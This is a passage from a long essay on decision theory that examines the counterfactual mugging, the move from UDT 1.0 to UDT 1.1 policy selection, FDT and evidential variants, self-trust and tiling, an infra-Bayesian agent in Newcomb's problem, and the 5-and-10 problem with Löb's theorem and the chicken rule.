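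The post then criticizes FDT's supporters for defending the theory on the grounds that payers are richer on average. An average over both sides of the coin is what matters to the self before the toss. Refusers are $10 ahead by the measure that matters to the woman who has seen heads. Using the average to show that she ought to pay therefore assumes that the earlier self's standpoint is the right one. The post makes the same charge against an EDT agent who defends her theory by saying that it does best given all her evidence. It doubts that there is a neutral way to settle which self's standpoint counts.

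The charge of circularity is fair, and it applies to UDT as much as to FDT. The comparison with Clare is less convincing as an explanation of why the selves disagree. Suppose Clare cares about Bob as much as she cares about herself. By the time anyone asks for her dollar, he has already lost the toss, so paying would cost her $1 and bring him nothing. If she updates on the toss, she still refuses. According to the post, she would pay if she cared about Bob's expected winnings from before the toss, but that is an odd thing to care about once the toss is over. Alice and a kind Clare disagree because they know different things, so making the selves unselfish wouldn't bring them into agreement.

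### When payers win on both sides

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) describes in two versions, removes the losing side of the coin. In the original version, the predictor tosses a coin and asks the woman for $100 whichever way it lands. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed the other way. If the coin lands heads, she ends up with:

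| | She would have paid after tails | She would have refused after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She pays after heads | $9,900 | −$100 |
| She refuses after heads | $10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is $100 better in each column, and the same is true after tails. An agent who holds her other response fixed therefore refuses on both sides and gets nothing, while an agent who pays on both sides gets $9,900 however the coin lands. The selves before the toss, after heads and after tails all do better if they belong to an agent who pays, so the argument for paying doesn't need to average over the two sides and avoids the charge of circularity.

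The refined version replaces the reward with a penalty. The predictor asks for $1, and does $1 million of damage if he has predicted, in a sealed envelope, that she would have refused had the coin landed the other way. One reader said he would refuse, since the other outcome doesn't exist. Another replied that the predictor would correctly foresee this refusal too, and that the damage would happen in the real world.

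These cases refute the principle that what you would have done after another outcome can never matter to you now. They don't show that anybody should pay the original mugger. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent can pay purely for her own benefit. She reasons in much the same way after heads and after tails, so paying now is evidence that she would also have paid after tails, and therefore that $10,000 is on its way. Paying only has to raise that probability by more than one percentage point. Her position is like that of a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, with two sides of a coin instead of two rooms. (One could weaken the link between her responses by asking for $200 after tails, but then she would need a rise of only two percentage points.)

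In the counterfactual mugging, the predictor gives the agent no money after heads, whatever she does or would have done. So she can consistently refuse the mugger and still pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent refuses in both cases and ends up worse off in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma however the coin lands, but she already faces the same objection in Newcomb's problem.

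### Caring about a branch that is not real

The woman who pays after heads gives up a real $10 for the sake of $100 in a world that she knows isn't actual. Dai suggested in a 2009 post that a general decision theory should assume by default the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure also exists physically. If so, the run of the program in which the coin lands tails exists too, and somebody in it really receives the $100. This makes the payment easy to understand, but a woman who accepts Nesov's description and rejects Tegmark's proposal still has no reason to pay. Dai adds that people might have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically, but nothing in the problem requires the woman to have such preferences.

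Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian's concern for total welfare, applied to one's possible selves. But a utilitarian who takes $10 from one person so that another can have $100 is helping a real person. If the woman pays after the coin lands heads, the only one who could benefit is a possible version of herself who never came to exist.

Another argument, from the comments on Nesov's post, starts with the predictor telling you that he would have given you $10,000, but didn't because you would have refused to pay if the coin had landed the other way. You would surely wish you were the sort of person who pays, so, the argument goes, you should be that sort of person. But a payer who loses the toss has just as much reason to wish she were the sort who refuses. Here too, choosing which regret to avoid means choosing a standpoint.

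In a more everyday case from the same discussion, a lottery company comes to your door with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys a ticket for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Several people agreed that you should pay him back. Others replied that you have a long relationship with your neighbour and want him to do the same again. He has also spent money on your behalf, while the predictor has spent nothing. These differences seem enough to explain why people would repay the neighbour, so the case gives little support for paying the predictor after losing the coin toss.

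A defender of UDT can also point out that anyone now thinking about the mugging is in the position of the self before the toss. Heads and tails are both still open to her, and the best plan by her present credences is to pay. This is a good reason to resolve now to pay any future mugger. But Nesov's woman first heard of the game after she had lost, and she may never have thought about anything like it.

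Scott Garrabrant draws a more radical conclusion in a remark quoted in the 2026 post. As far as he knows, every argument for maximising expected utility assumes or implies that you stop caring about possible worlds where an observation went differently. He thinks people should drop that assumption, and that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake. If he is right, the mugging is an awkward argument for UDT 1.0, whose formula maximises an expected utility.

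It seems possible to care about branches that one knows aren't real. An agent who weighs them by her earlier credences has consistent preferences among policies and can act on them without believing anything false. None of these arguments shows that an agent who doesn't care about such branches is making a mistake.

### What becomes of selfish values

Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory when he wrote, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), that he himself wasn't sure whether UDT was on the right track. The first open problem he lists is indexical values, which refer to the person who has them. If Clare wants *herself* to be happy, her value is indexical, unlike a wish for everyone called Clare to be happy. UDT assumes that agents have no indexical values, a limitation that came up earlier with the Bomb, but humans seem to have them.

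An earlier post of Dai's, *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on what it perceives.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designers include a detailed description of the agent whose welfare counts.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

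Agents with the first or third design refuse the mugger, because after heads they care only about what happens to people who have seen heads. They would also want to change themselves if they saw the problem coming. The second design avoids this, but Dai points out that humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter objected that a person doesn't need a description, because her goals can point to whoever holds them. A related suggestion was that we care about our own pleasures because they are the only ones we feel. Dai replied that this amounts to the first design and has the same problems.

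He also gives an example without a coin or a predictor. A selfish woman is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the woman may become either copy, so she wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. Afterwards, the chooser is selfish too, so she takes the 1 unit.

An agent who discovers this conflict in her values could freeze them so that later observations don't narrow them further. If she does this after the coin has landed heads, she still refuses to pay the present mugger but will pay the next one. She could instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind her values to an earlier point. Then she pays the present mugger too. But if she rewinds to before her first observation, she cares about everyone equally and is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't know which she should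 do, or whether she should keep her conflicting values to avoid a decision theory that is too alien.

A commenter on the 2023 post compares such an agent to the man who planned to wait for $100 and then took $60. In both cases, versions of one person want different things, and the commenter thinks rational agents should resolve this by negotiating among themselves. Copies who live side by side might be able to negotiate because each can offer the other something, but the woman who has seen heads can expect nothing in return from a self who saw tails.

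Armstrong's treatment of Sleeping Beauty suggests that disputes about self-locating credence are really disputes about preferences. If so, Dai also finds it unclear where those preferences should come from, and he notes that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

Another of his puzzles challenges the claim that UDT agents end up richer. Suppose nearly everyone in a population follows UDT and a few people follow CDT. They meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. Suppose also that the payoffs are the same as for the twins and there are 99 UDT agents for every CDT agent. A UDT agent expects her partner to reason as she does, so she cooperates and gets about 1.98 on average. A CDT agent defects and gets about 2.98. The CDT agents do well because they are a small group exploiting the cooperation of a larger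 one, but a few UDT agents among many CDT agents would gain no such advantage, since everybody would defect. So in Dai's population, a CDT agent who cares only about her own payoff has no reason to want to become a UDT agent.

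## Choosing one response or a whole policy

The woman who faced the mugger had only one response to choose, so she had nothing to coordinate. When an agent has to respond to several observations, UDT 1.0 can lead to a bad result even though each response is the best she can find when she considers it separately.

### Two buttons and an erased memory

A woman chooses between a red button and a green one. The experimenter then erases her memory of the choice, tells her that this is the second round, and has her choose again. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. She heard these rules beforehand and still remembers them.

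She should obviously press green twice. But Demski and colleagues point out that a UDT 1.0 agent may press red. Let r be her credence that she presses red in the other round, and suppose it is the same whichever button she is considering now. The buttons are worth:

- green: 10 × (1 − r)
- red: 5 × r

Red is better when r is above 2/3. At 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. If both selves think this way, both press red, and she gets $5 instead of $10. Each self was right about the other, so neither discovers a mistake. (Forgetful selves can get stuck in the same way under CDT and EDT.)

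The problem arises because she hears the announcement only in the second round. Her two selves therefore have different observations, and UDT 1.0 varies her response to one observation at a time. If the experimenter said nothing, both rounds would look the same to her, so a single response would apply in both, and she would press green.

She would also press green if she thought her two responses were closely linked. If pressing green now would make her at least 50% confident of pressing it in the other round, green is worth at least $5, so it is at least as good as red. Wei Dai relied on such links before he found an apparent counterexample. In a remark that *UDT1.01* quotes, he explained that he had expected choosing each act well to produce the best overall strategy, because UDT 1.0 considers how different instances of an agent are logically correlated.

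A close link between two agents' choices can fail to help them. Suppose an experimenter copies a woman, tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2, and gives each $10 if one presses a red button and the other a green one. If a copy thinks they will press the same button with probability m, she expects to win $10 × (1 − m) whichever button she presses, so neither looks better. The more alike she believes they are, the less she expects to win. She needs to consider the plan "red if I am number 1, green if I am number 2", which UDT 1.0 never evaluates.

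Dai's remedy, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), was UDT 1.1. In the notation already used for UDT 1.0, with Π for the set of all policies, the agent's policy is

π\* = the policy π in Π that maximises E_p(u | π\* = π)

The two buttons give four policies. Pressing green in both rounds is worth $10, pressing red in both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. She therefore presses green, and her credence r no longer matters because she doesn't have to guess what her other self will do.

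*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the same procedure as an algorithm. Before reading its input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It then returns the output that the best mapping assigns to the input it received. If it stores the best mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

For the numbered copies, two policies tie at $10, since either copy could be the one who presses red. Both copies do the same calculation, so any fixed tie-breaking rule, even an arbitrary one like alphabetical order, will lead them to the same policy.

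### FDT and players with different roles

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT also selects one act for one input. They say in a footnote that the agent chooses among policies in their preferred version, and that this makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in the ones their paper discusses.

The policy version settles the case of the twins with different hats. Each twin chooses a whole function from hat colour to action, so "cooperate whatever the colour of my hat" is one of her options, and she needs no separate link between the outputs for the two colours.

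In an asymmetric game, where the players have different roles, an agent needs to choose among policies as well as treat the two outputs as linked. Suppose a twin who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3, and an experimenter numbers the twins at random before they choose. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If number 1 cooperates and number 2 defects, number 1 gets nothing and number 2 gets 10. By the credences she had before hearing her number, a twin expects 5 from that plan, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. An FDT agent who chooses among policies can follow the plan, but one who assumes that both twins will do the same thing never considers it.

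But the twin who hears that she is number 1 then has to cooperate even though she knows that only the other twin will gain. The policy version of FDT therefore makes coordination easier but creates more cases like the counterfactual mugging.

### Learning from the next act or from the whole plan

A similar choice arises for EDT once an agent makes several decisions in a row. In Everitt and colleagues' model of such an agent, a hidden state, such as the contents of a box, can influence both what he does and what he perceives. Let h be the history so far, a his next act, e what he perceives next, and π his policy for all later acts. He could predict e by using any of these probabilities:

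- action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
- policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, π)
- causal: P(e | h, do(a))

Everitt and colleagues describe the first as learning from "what I do next" and the second as learning from "the kind of agent I am".

They compare the rules in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty. One plan is to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever is in it. Under the action-evidential rule, looking is no evidence about the contents, so the agent expects to find the million half the time, and the plan is worth $500,000. Under the policy-evidential rule, he also takes into account that he will take only the opaque box. This makes it 99% likely that the box is full, so the plan is worth $990,000.

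Even so, neither evidential agent looks. Like the EDT agent who wanted a blindfold, each would take both boxes after seeing the contents, so he couldn't carry out the plan. Everitt and colleagues accept a plan only if the agent would still want to follow it at every step. Both agents therefore leave the box closed and take it alone, which is also worth $990,000. A UDT 1.1 agent could safely look, because she would keep to her policy afterwards. So conditioning on a whole policy doesn't by itself make an agent updateless.

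The two evidential rules give different advice in another of their examples. A parasite makes people fond of cats and makes them ill. An agent can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it, and he may later meet a kitten. As in the smoking lesion, petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless but is evidence of having the parasite. A policy-evidential agent notes that he wouldn't pet a kitten if he met one, concludes that he is probably healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. An action-evidential agent gets this reassurance only if he meets a kitten, so he sees the doctor. A CDT agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

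The familiar complaint against EDT is stronger here, since the policy-evidential agent passes up a cure because of how he would treat a kitten that may never appear. But such reasoning has a limit. He can't make rain less likely by resolving to do something very improbable if it rains, because he wouldn't want to do it once it was raining.

CDT has only one extension because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on all the agent's later acts gives the same prediction of what he perceives next as intervening on his next act alone. An intervention cuts the links from the hidden state to an act, so the later acts give him no evidence about that state. In the problem with the box he can look into, a CDT agent values taking both boxes at $501,000 whether or not he looks.

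### A causal theory of policies

Choosing among policies can sometimes change a causal theorist's advice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a researcher who has read a trading program's source code and can predict it perfectly. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, so he releases it only if he is sure the program will pay.

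Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent instead compares policies without updating on the release, it finds that a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a version of CDT that chooses among policies would refuse. This is consistent with the result about CDT's single extension, because Everitt and colleagues' agent updates on everything it has perceived, while this agent doesn't update on the release.

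Soares and Fallenstein then change the order of events. The researcher first copies the program's original code. The program then has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse all such demands, and the researcher decides afterwards whether to release the virus. He predicts what the program will do by reasoning about his copy. A program that uses a causal supposition rule treats its choice as having no effect on what the copy would do. If it expects the copy not to rewrite itself, it also expects blackmail, and then it would rather be able to pay. It might spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. If the program instead treats the copy's choice as varying with its own, it rewrites itself, and the researcher never releases the virus.

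Comparing policies extends a decision to the agent's responses to other observations, but a decision theory still needs a supposition rule to determine what else depends on those responses.

### When an agent leaves its later selves alone

Before the prediction, Everitt and colleagues' CDT agent would pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines him $2,000 if he later takes both boxes. He expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Their evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they wouldn't sign.

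Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has no reason to buy a constraint of this kind or otherwise rewrite its later selves. In their terms, one agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second. A property of an agent *tiles* if earlier agent-moments trust later ones to keep it. UDT looks like a promising candidate for tiling, because it is meant to make an agent do what she would have committed herself to doing. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a theorem showing that UDT tiles.

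In their model, some acts rewrite the agent's responses to particular observations. Each such act has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Given any policy that includes self-modifications, they replace each one with its counterpart and write the responses it would have forced directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modifications are left. The resulting *effective policy* produces the same outward behaviour.

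The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only the fairness condition, under which policies with the same effective policy are worth the same. Any self-modifying policy has the same effective policy as its rewritten version, which contains no self-modifications, so the two are worth the same. A self-modifying policy can therefore never be strictly better than every policy without self-modifications, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

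Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent picks all its responses in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one's judgement. Even if the later self reruns the calculation, it only looks up what the plan already contains. They cite the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff put forward in 2013. Under this principle, a theorem about self-trust should allow for an earlier self who can't predict what the later one will do and trusts it for more general reasons.

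Expecting a powerful agent to plan everything at once is also unrealistic. With two possible acts for each of 30 possible observations, there are 2^30 policies, or more than a billion. A UDT 1.0 agent compares just two acts when an observation arrives and leaves its other choices for later.

### What UDT 1.0 has to assume

No such theorem holds for UDT 1.0 without further assumptions, and the two-button example is a counterexample. In the first round, a woman who is 90% sure that her later self will press red values pressing red now at $4.50. If she could press green and also rewrite her later self to press green, she would get $10, so she would pay up to $5.50 for the rewrite.

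Demski and colleagues' first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each act in that policy to be at least as good as the act it would choose. The two-button case violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green looks worse in each round. Where the condition holds, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this self-trust comes directly from what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

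Their second theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. Each self-modification may change only one response, to a different observation, and may not install another self-modification. Suppose the agent now considers an act that would rewrite its response to a later observation. It can argue as follows:

1. By a fairness assumption, rewriting the later response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it when the later self was going to respond that way anyway.
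2. This can't be worth more than the best available pair of responses, one for now and one for later.
3. If the later self chooses whichever response belongs to the best pair, the agent expects at least the value of that pair.
4. The agent is certain that UDT 1.0, choosing the later response on its own, would pick the response that belongs to the best pair.
5. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, so supposing that it does adds nothing. Some ordinary act is therefore worth at least as much now as the rewriting.

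The agent needs to know only how its later self will choose, not which response it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires. The weak point is the third step, where the agent must value that unknown choice at least as highly as the best pair, and not just expect its later self to choose well. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that this requirement almost violates the principle. They also admit that the agent must reason accurately about its own expectations, which a real agent with limited time for calculation may be unable to do. They present these results as preliminary sketches.

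The fourth step again assumes away the coordination failures that led Dai to replace UDT 1.0. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an agent with badly coordinated selves has a good reason to rewrite them. Neither version yet explains how an agent could leave real work to its later selves and still have good grounds to trust them, because UDT 1.1 leaves them no work and UDT 1.0 requires the agent to start with remarkably accurate expectations about choices it hasn't made.

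### A learner whose policy affects its rewards

The difference between acts and policies also matters in reinforcement learning, where a program tries acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The usual theory assumes that rewards depend on the agent's acts and not on its policy. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption if the predictor reads the agent's policy. Suppose a program chooses at random, taking one box half the time and both boxes the other half, and records what each act earns. The predictor's forecast doesn't depend on how each random draw comes out, so on average the program earns more when it takes both boxes, and the difference is the contents of the transparent box. The program therefore learns to take both, the predictor adjusts its forecast, and the program's rewards fall.

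In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares policies instead. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. Such an agent averages over its hypotheses as usual where it has grounds for probabilities. Where it has none, it keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy whose worst predicted result across the set is best.

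When an observation rules out some course of events, an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it had expected there to a running total, whereas an ordinary Bayesian drops that course of events from the calculation. The running total keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original ranking of policies. If the mugger's coin landed heads, the agent would presumably still count the $100 it could have won after tails, much as a UDT agent does.

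In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, reads that policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability αp + (1 − α)(1 − p), which is p for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for a random one. The agent's average reward in dollars is ten times the probability of that forecast, plus 1 − p for the times it also takes the transparent box. The reward changes by 20α − 11 per unit of p, so always taking one box is best when accuracy is above 55%, and always taking both is best below it. This is the same threshold as before for boxes in this ratio. With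 a 90% accurate predictor, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. With a random predictor, they earn $5 and $6.

The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy level tested, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum. At an accuracy of exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same.

This shows that the program works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesian decision theory. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, as they acknowledge. An EDT agent who compared policies would have calculated the same rewards and switched at the same point. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent takes one box for the right reason, while an EDT agent gets the causal structure wrong and can choose badly in similar problems. That may be true, but this test can't confirm it,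 because both agents would behave the same way.

The worst-case rule made a difference in their other experiments, which had no predictor. In one, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms, and in risky worlds the arm that usually gave the higher reward sometimes lost the agent 1,000 units. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6 units, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

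Aryal and colleagues' program so far handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. In their Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing before it chooses, so its policy is a single probability. In the two-button case the agent would have to coordinate its responses to different observations, which this experiment doesn't test.

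## The program that reasons about its own choice between five and ten dollars

A UDT agent evaluates a response by supposing that it will give that response, and it is meant to do this before it knows what its response will be. A program that can read its own code may learn its response too early, even in a problem with no predictor, copies or coin. In the simplest example, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which gives it the bill it chooses. It cares only about money, so it should obviously take the $10.

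*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that looks sensible but takes the $5. It spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it always finds such a proof if it searches for long enough.

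### A proof that makes itself true

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true. So if the program takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is vacuously true.

This shows only that the program could believe the sentence without contradiction. To show that it will, we need Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose a system can prove, for some statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", this is

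□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it could then prove 0 = 1. This is surprising because we would expect a sound system to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the quoted statement is equivalent to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

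Now let P be "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. With enough time, the program finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code and the world's.
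5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The program finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Each step is valid, and the program correctly predicts that it will get $5, so experience gives it no reason to choose differently.

The problem affects agents that compare acts. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that an agent is safe if it only looks for an act that provably earns at least, say, $7. Its proof is about the act it then takes, so the proof can't be vacuous. A maximiser also needs to know what the acts it won't take would earn. A "meliorizer", which keeps to a fallback act unless it can prove that another is better, has the same problem, so realistic agents don't escape it just because they can seldom prove that an act is the best one. Demski and Garrabrant's program is a meliorizer with the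 $10 as its fallback.

They admit that this choice of fallback makes the failure easier to produce. A program could instead search for any proof of what both acts earn, shortest proofs first, and take the better act. Here it would take the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer when the world becomes more complicated. If the world did a long calculation before paying out the $10, the program might find the spurious proof first.

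### Supposing something mathematically false

Using probabilities in place of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If an EDT agent is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so the expected value of taking the $10 is undefined because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. With a little doubt, the agent can do the calculation, but the result can still lead it to choose badly. Suppose the agent would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that repairs would cost $20. Taking the $10 would then be evidence of the damage, so the agent expects to lose $10 overall by taking it and takes the $5 instead.

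A CDT agent has an easier time. It imagines its gripper closing on the $10 bill and cuts the links between its code and that movement. Even if its code provably outputs "take the $5", the imagined scene contains no contradiction. (A CDT agent does need a causal graph in which its act is a single node, and Soares and Fallenstein note that it isn't obvious how to get one from a description of transistors.)

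An FDT or UDT agent can't cut the links there, because it varies the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. As with the twins, it therefore has to suppose something mathematically false to evaluate any option it won't take. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, which is a kind of what philosophers call a counterpossible. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so once the program can prove that it takes the $5, it can prove both that taking the $10 would earn $10 and that taking the $10 would earn nothing.

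Some impossible suppositions seem to have sensible consequences. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the unproved claim that whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly. We can reason about how the internet's encryption would fail if the claim were true, and that reasoning would still seem right even if somebody proved the claim false. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to explain why it seems right.

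One could also weaken the agent's logic until Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. For example, these logics usually assume an agent knows that whatever it knows is true. By Löb's argument, it then knows every statement, including false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that keep the agent's beliefs consistent, but a decision theory would still have to specify what the agent should suppose about acts it won't take.

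### A node drawn by hand

The choice between the two bills is easy to evaluate with the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares use for FDT. One node stands for the output of the program's decision procedure, with an arrow to the bill it takes and another from the bill to its winnings. The agent sets the node to "$10", follows the arrows and calculates winnings of $10. Any proof about the node's actual value is irrelevant, because setting the node replaces that value.

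But someone has to draw the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to having the agent do it. The agent must recognise its own algorithm elsewhere in the world, even if it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It must also work out how changing one algorithm's output would affect other algorithms that don't refer to it. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma faces an opponent who copies her act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The correct graph has two arrows pointing to his act, one from her algorithm and one from a source of chance. She couldn't draw this graph just by finding exact copies of her algorithm.

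No one can yet infer such a graph from observation either. MacDermott and colleagues think doing so would require something like a formal theory of logical causation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that supporters of FDT hope to do without the graph by conditioning on the procedure's output like any other fact. Without a new account of conditioning, the agent would again be dividing by zero.

### Taking the act one has ruled out

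Under another repair, the chicken rule, an agent that proves it won't take some act immediately takes that act. An agent with a consistent logic therefore can't prove that it won't take a given act.

Suppose the program with the two bills checks this rule before anything else. If it proved P, it could also prove that it doesn't take the $10 bill, because taking it would yield both the $0 implied by P and the $10 the world pays. The rule would then make it take the $10. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. A consistent logic contains no proof that would trigger the rule, so the program never has to act on it. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that, for a class of simple logical agents in predictable worlds, playing chicken like this is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour.

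Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based UDT gets the same protection from the order of its search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the acts in turn for a proof that the act leads to that outcome, and it takes the first act for which it finds one. With the two bills, it starts with $10. If it could prove that it won't take the $5 bill, it would have a vacuous proof that taking the $5 bill earns $10, and so it would take that bill. This would contradict what it had proved, so a consistent logic contains no proof that the program won't take the $5 bill. The program does find the non-vacuous proof that taking the $10 bill earns $10, so it takes that bill.

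This version of UDT needs no graph. Against her twin, an agent finds no proof of an outcome of 3, then finds that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. The proof itself takes account of every copy, however deeply the world's code buries it. But the method has several costs:

- It needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it is a definition of the best act and not a practical algorithm.
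- It can't weigh risks, because it looks for proofs of particular outcomes.
- It can misjudge other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "low", for a payoff of 1, though "medium" would pay 2 and "high" 3. Since it provably never outputs "medium", it is vacuously true that "medium" would earn it 3, and the method may recommend "medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "low" written on it would count as an agent too.

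The ability to prove what others will do can also hurt an agent. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein retell, a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each is paid the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to at most 10. The person has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

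The chicken rule also has a technical weakness. In the online discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant notes that an agent with a haphazard proof search might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The rule would then not trigger, and the spurious argument could still succeed.

### Forgetting one's code, or having a different one

If the problem is that an agent knows too much about itself, it could set some of that knowledge aside. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes constructing a counterfactual by erasing information until more than one choice is consistent with what remains. An agent that knows it maximises money can consistently take only the $10, so it has nothing to decide. It should therefore forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are then 5p +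 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero, so it takes the $10. On this view, the chicken rule is a trick that makes an agent act as though it had forgotten what it knows about itself.

The suppositions are consistent, which is an advantage over FDT's, but it is hard to decide what knowledge to erase. For example, a woman facing transparent boxes is supposed to forget that she can see the million. She then compares people who take one box with people who take both, and leaves the $1,000. But a CDT agent would refuse to forget what she sees, and the proposal gives her no independent reason to forget it. In this case, choosing what to erase already settles whether to be updateless.

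Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that after taking one box she could choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both she could choose between nothing and $10 million. If she forgets that she prefers more money, she can't tell what taking one box or taking both is worth. The post proposes comparing policies that cover all three choices.

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on these problems at MIRI, suggests that an agent supposing it had acted differently should also suppose that its code was different, while keeping logic fixed. For example, a robot might read that its code is A and later find that A, given what the robot had seen, outputs "take the $5". It can't consistently suppose that A outputs "take the $10". But it can suppose that if it had taken the $10, its code would have been B, and it would have read B. A proof about A then implies nothing about the supposed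 world, so the spurious argument fails without a chicken rule. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code.

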